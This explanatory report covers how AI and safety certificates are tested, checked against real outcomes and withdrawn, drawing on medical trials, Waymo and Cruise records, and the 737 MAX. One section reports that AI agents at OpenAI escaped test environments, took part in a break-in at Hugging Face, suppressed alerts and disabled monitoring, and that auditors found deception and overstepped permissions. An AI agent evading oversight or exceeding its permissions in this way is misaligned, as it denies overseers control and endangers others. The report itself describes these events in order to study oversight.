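Most organisations that approve things have a record of their decisions. Suppose a committee has approved all 50 submissions it considered. If 10% of submissions are unfit and the committee catches 80% of those, it should refuse 8% and approve 92%. The chance of 50 approvals in a row would then be 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. Mistaken refusals of fit submissions would make that chance even lower.

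So an unbroken record needs explaining. The committee may be weak, but other explanations fit the record about as well:

| Explanation | Assumptions | Chance of 50 approvals |
|---|---|---:|
| The committee works as claimed | 10% unfit; catches 80% | 1.5% |
| The committee is weak | 10% unfit; catches 20% | 36% |
| Nearly all submissions are fit | 1% unfit; catches 80% | 67% |
| Teams withdraw most unfit proposals first | 10% of proposals unfit, four-fifths of them withdrawn; catches 80% of the rest | 42% |
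| Many submissions are near-copies | Ten groups of five, with one decision per group; 10% of groups unfit; catches 80% | 43% |

Instead of refusing, the committee may also have approved models "subject to" further tests that nobody later checked, or kept postponing decisions until the team found a new argument.

The record should still change an outsider's mind. Suppose an outsider is 90% confident that the committee catches 80% of unfit submissions, and thinks the only alternative is that it approves everything. If 10% of submissions are unfit and none of the other explanations applies, 50 straight approvals should reduce that confidence to about 12%.

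Informal withdrawal is probably the most common innocent explanation for an unbroken record of approvals. A team hears that the committee has doubts and withdraws its proposal before the vote. This can mean the approval process is working well, since it stops an unfit product from launching without a public fight. GPT-6.1 Astra may have ended this way. If OpenAI's managers dropped it before any formal vote, the advisory group could have approved every proposal it voted on even though the company stopped a model.

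Without records, though, nobody can tell whether a committee refuses nothing because teams fear it and withdraw unfit proposals, or because it is idle. A team can also withdraw a proposal, remove the awkward finding and submit it again. The organisation should therefore open a file when a team first asks for a launch date, and keep it open if the team withdraws. If the figures for a working committee apply, and teams withdraw every unfit proposal it would catch, the files should show about four withdrawals for every 50 approvals. If they show none, fear of the committee does not explain the lack of refusals.

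Organisations that make many similar decisions can also check whether results cluster just inside the limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. If the shop's agents keep scoring 0.9% against a limit of 1%, somebody should repeat the tests.

### Planting an unfit submission

Frontier developers release too few models for anyone to learn much from their records. Even a committee that works as claimed would approve eight submissions in a row about half the time. The organisation can learn more by planting a submission that the committee should refuse, much as testers plant faults for overseers to find.

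Somebody outside the launch team prepares the planted file. It might describe an old model with a serious fault that the committee's members don't know about, or rely on a survey that couldn't have revealed a serious risk. The committee should know that these tests happen, but not when. One person outside the committee holds a sealed note identifying the planted file and makes sure that nothing launches as a result. Real submissions should continue in the meantime.

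The test should also cover what happens after the committee votes. If it refuses approval, testers should check whether the release software blocks the model or whether an engineer with a deadline can still push it through. If a senior manager overrules the refusal, testers should check whether the written reason reaches the board.

A handful of planted files can't measure precisely how often the committee refuses unfit files. If it refuses four out of five, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. But if it would approve even one obviously unfit file, that is worth knowing before a real one arrives, and the discussion before the decision would show whether anyone had read the evidence.

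Planted files can't test whether people are protected from retaliation, because everyone soon learns that the refusal was part of an exercise. The board has to test that by following what happens to people who refuse to approve real launches. It could ask an outsider to compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues over the two years after the refusal, and to interview any refusers who left.

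## Comparing certificates with outcomes and withdrawing them

Suppose the shop approves the refund agent, and the agent starts issuing refunds. The certificate was a prediction of how often the agent would make mistakes, and the shop can now check whether that prediction was right. Comparing test results with real use is called outcome validation. A tester who never does it can keep using a bad test for years, because every system that passes looks like a success.

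### Setting up the comparison

The shop and the tester should choose the outcome they will measure before the agent's release, and define it so that different people would count the same cases. People could disagree about whether the agent "caused serious harm", so a better definition is "paid more than £100 to someone other than the customer", which anyone with the bank records can check. The definition should also say how long the shop will keep looking for cases, since a customer may take weeks to notice a missing refund. Someone who doesn't know the agent's test scores should decide the doubtful cases.

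Next, the shop needs more than one way to learn of failures, such as customer complaints and a monthly check of payments against orders. It also has to count how often the agent is used, because 12 failures in 5,000 uses is a failure rate 100 times higher than 12 in 500,000.

Each report should record the agent's version and settings, so that the tester can link the failure to that version's test results. A tester that has certified many agents can check whether those with better scores fail less often. A tester that has certified only one can compare the kinds of failure in the test with those in actual use. If the agent caught every forged receipt in the test but forged receipts cause most of the shop's losses, the forgeries in the test were probably too crude.

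The tester then compares the failure rate with the rate on the certificate and looks for the cause of any gap. If the developer has changed the agent, or the shop now uses it for customers the certificate didn't cover, the original test may have been sound. If neither has happened, the tester should suspect the test and add the kind of case it lacked. The shop also has to decide whether to treat the certificate as valid in the meantime.

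### Twelve failures in 50,000 uses

Suppose the certificate allows one serious failure in 10,000 uses, and the shop receives 12 reports in the first 50,000. The expected number is at most 5. Twelve could still be bad luck, and the shop can calculate how bad. If failures are independent and λ of them are expected, the chance of exactly k is:

λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With λ at 5, the chance of 12 or more failures is about 0.5%, so an agent exactly at its limit would do this badly in about one such period in 200. The best estimate of the agent's real failure rate is 2.4 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.2, so the shop has good reason to think the certificate is wrong.

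Somebody should read the 12 reports before acting. If four are duplicates, eight failures remain, and an agent at its limit would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. If one faulty update caused nine of the 12, the failures aren't independent and the calculation doesn't apply. In that case, the shop should withdraw the update, whatever it decides about the certificate.

Under-reporting makes 12 reports look worse. If people report only half of all serious failures, an agent at its limit would generate 2.5 reports on average, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 80,000. But under-reporting does most damage when the number of reports is low. Suppose the shop had received only four, which appears to be within the limit:

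| Share of failures reported | Expected reports at the limit | Chance of four or more reports | Best estimate of real failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 5 | 73% | 4 |
| Half | 2.5 | 24% | 8 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 4% | 16 |

If people report every failure, four complaints are unremarkable. If they report only a quarter of failures, the agent probably fails about three times as often as the certificate allows. The shop can estimate the share reported by checking how many of the wrong payments in its bank records led to a complaint.

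### Doctors' exam scores and their patients' deaths

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether a test of people predicts outcomes. Doctors in the United States must pass a three-step licensing examination, the USMLE. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked the scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania who had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic lung disease.

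For each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score, the odds that a patient died in hospital were 6% lower (95% interval 1% to 11%). The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and for some characteristics of the doctors and hospitals. About 2.7% of the patients in the sample died, so the difference is roughly 1.5 deaths per 1,000 patients, which adds up across a whole health service.

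Doctors with high scores may differ from others in other ways, so the result doesn't show that knowing more exam answers saves lives. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* argues that crediting a patient's outcome to one doctor's score oversimplifies the work of a team. The figures partly support this, since Abulela and colleagues attributed only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals. Three of the four researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam data and has an interest in showing that the exam works.

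*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* similarly reports that doctors who did badly in two sets of postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later. It also describes a 2014 American study in which patients of foreign-trained doctors with lower licensing scores had higher mortality a decade after the exam.

In all these studies, people who never pass the exam don't get a licence, so nobody can see how their patients would have fared. AI certificates have the same problem. The missing data make a good test look weaker than it is. Suppose exam scores and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates, and both follow a normal curve. The correlation among practising doctors falls to about 0.33 if only the top half get a licence, and to about 0.23 if only the top tenth do. Abulela and colleagues therefore expect their result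 to understate the true association. They also didn't test any particular pass mark, so a licensing board can't use the study to judge whether its own pass mark is set correctly.

A developer that shelves a model after bad test results likewise never learns whether the model would have done harm. The shop can partly solve this problem by letting a refund agent that failed its test read real requests and recommend decisions without issuing refunds. If its recommendations are as good as the staff's, the test was probably too strict. This method doesn't work for a model that failed because criminals might misuse it, since the harm would depend on what criminals did with it.

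### High scores that didn't help patients

Some AI systems do well in tests and then help people much less than the scores suggest. Andrew Bean and his colleagues ran a randomised trial in which members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had a language model to consult, and the rest used whatever they normally would.

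The trial had 1,298 participants, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone chose the right action, such as going to hospital, 56% of the time, while people using them did so 44% of the time. People with a model did no better on either task than people without one.

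Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to work out why accuracy fell. It dropped from 95% to 83% when patients' own messages replaced complete descriptions by doctors, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. The researchers attribute the remaining drop, to 34%, to what people did with the answers. The size of each drop depends on the order in which one considers the causes, but the analysis suggests that a more realistic benchmark would close only about half the gap. Testers have to watch people use the system to measure the rest.

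The trial used models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Hua and colleagues tested three models in July 2026 with scripts for four imaginary patients. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model offered home remedies before the patient had answered any question. One script began with vomiting and possible food poisoning, and the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. None of the models had begun by asking about long-term illness or medication. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, none of the 12 conversations began with home remedies. This is a small demonstration without real patients, but it suggests that one of the original problems persists and that developers could reduce it with little effort.

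*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven fairly recent models on the records of 39,375 real patients at a Greek hospital. The best model matched the doctors' urgency rating 61.7% of the time. Because the doctors' judgement was also the answer key, the study can't show who was right when a model and the doctors disagreed.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured what happened to patients. The trial's 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treated 9,691 patients. About half of the officers had a language model that commented on their notes as they worked. Experts judged that these officers more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of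 their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed this to a small advantage for the model, which chance could easily explain. A certificate based on the quality of the notes would have implied a benefit to patients that the trial did not detect.

An older case shows how long a weak system can stay in use before outsiders check it. Epic, a medical records software company, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's warnings with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the usual alert setting, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis even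 though it flagged 18% of all patients. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model first, and later revised the model.

The hospitals held the outcome data themselves, and because about 7% of the patients developed sepsis, one hospital could gather enough cases within a year. For most serious failures of AI systems, the organization using the system doesn't hold the outcome data and couldn't gather enough cases in that time.

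### Counting rare crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the fullest safety records of any AI system. Companies that run such cars must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its reported crashes over 7.1 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later comparison over 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

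Insurance claims provide a separate check, because a crash that nobody reports to the police may still lead to a claim. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

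Waymo helped compile both sets of figures and had to make choices that affect the results, such as how to correct for minor crashes that human drivers never report. Chen and Shladover made a more independent comparison in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), using data that the companies had filed with regulators. Waymo's crash rate over about a million driverless miles in San Francisco was lower than that of human ride-hailing drivers. Its competitor Cruise had a much higher rate than the human drivers over about 750,000 miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It can't show how often driverless cars crash, but its results fit Waymo's account of which crashes became rarer.

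These results don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are so rare. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo said that its 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences only in less severe crashes. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to travel about 250 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. With one death, they would need about 390 million. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, so it has probably reached 250 million since.

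But Waymo keeps changing its software. If a certificate covers only one version, and the company replaces that version every few months, no version may drive far enough to show whether it reduces deaths. Certifiers then have to assume that the record of earlier versions carries over, or rely on more common outcomes such as injuries. An 80% drop in injury crashes makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't prove it. Agweyu and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Kenya, where they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

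### When the developer holds the data

Cruise's later history shows why a regulator needs more than the developer's account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash.

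AI developers usually hold even more of the evidence, since many failures happen on their own computers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI has told officials it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases are not all confirmed cyberattacks.

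The disclosures undermine some earlier assurances more than others. OpenAI had treated its test environments as isolated, but they weren't. In early October it reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so any earlier safety argument that relied on such monitoring needs to be reviewed. METR's Frontier Risk Report from May has held up better, since the deception and overstepping of permissions it described resemble what happened in July. The July incident provides little evidence for or against METR's more reassuring conclusion about what an active investigation would uncover, because nobody was investigating the agents until after the attack.

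It is hard to judge whether 80 failures is a lot. That would be about 1 in 1,250 if there were 100,000 test runs, and 1 in 125,000 if there were 10 million. OpenAI never published a tolerated rate for such failures, so nobody can do the calculation the shop did for its 12 reports. The number may also rise because OpenAI is looking harder for failures. In September it said it would disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. This is a good policy, but it will make OpenAI look worse than a developer that doesn't disclose them.

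Outsiders can correct for this only if they see the underlying records. ITPro reports that Apollo Research's access at OpenAI will include flagged behaviour and records of when the company intervened. Apollo could publish the share of serious cases in those records that OpenAI had disclosed, even if the details have to stay secret.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its testing and endangered people by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The office also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment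 without proper oversight.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

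The state is suing under a consumer protection law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and under public nuisance law. It asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, and a court order on how it tests models would affect it far more.

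If California wins on the first claim, developers will have a stronger reason to check their safety statements against their own incident records. They may also make vaguer statements, because a certificate that gives a failure rate is easier to prove wrong in court than a promise to take safety seriously. Legislators could prevent this by requiring specific claims.

### Expiry dates and changes to the system

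The simplest way to end a certificate is to give it an expiry date, because it then lapses even if nobody notices a problem. But a one-year term is too long for an agent that changes every month, and may be needlessly short for one that never changes.

Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest "live certification" as an alternative to a fixed term. Someone would keep a current record of the facts the certificate depends on. If one changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. Companies would tell the auditor about changes in advance. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

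It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold. Retesting everything after every small update would be too expensive, and developers might put off useful repairs to avoid it. One compromise is to rerun a short, secret set of tests after each update and repeat the full test if the results change by more than an agreed amount. Some changes should void the certificate without any test, such as giving the refund agent access to a new payment system or raising its limit from £200 to £2,000.

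### Who withdraws a certificate, and when

The certificate should also name the number of failures that will end it, since everyone involved will find reasons to wait once money is at stake. Suppose the refund agent's certificate requires an investigation at ten serious failures in 50,000 uses and a suspension at 12. If people report every failure, the rule would work as follows:

| Real failure rate | Chance of ten or more | Chance of 12 or more |
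|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 54% | 30% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 93% | 82% |

The rule rarely suspends an agent that meets its limit, but it has a 70% chance of leaving an agent with twice the permitted failure rate in service. If failures can kill people, the certifier should suspend after fewer failures and accept more false alarms. It should also account for the way repeated checks add to the risk of a false alarm. If each monthly check of a sound system has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%.

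The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when regulators don't decide in advance what would ground an aircraft. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them in March 2019, after the second crash and after many other countries had done so. A rule agreed before the first crash might have required the FAA to ground the fleet once it made that estimate.

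A suspension should take effect immediately, because a developer that can keep its certificate valid by appealing will always appeal. The suspension should last for a fixed period, during which the developer can dispute the reports. At the end of the period, the certifier restores, narrows or withdraws the certificate and publishes the reason.

The body that issued a certificate can normally withdraw it, but it may be reluctant to admit a mistake or lose a client. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, which could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's credentials. They also suggest a public tracker that shows each company's latest audit conclusions and is updated after material changes. If the oversight body revokes a tester's credentials, it should also mark every certificate that tester issued as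 under review and arrange retests, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

Withdrawing a certificate doesn't by itself take a system out of use. California could stop Cruise's driverless taxis because they needed a state permit, but most AI systems don't need one. Customers can get some of the same protection from a purchase contract that lets them stop using the system and get their money back if its certificate lapses. Even a court order can't recall the copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, so testers should demand much stronger evidence before certifying such a model.
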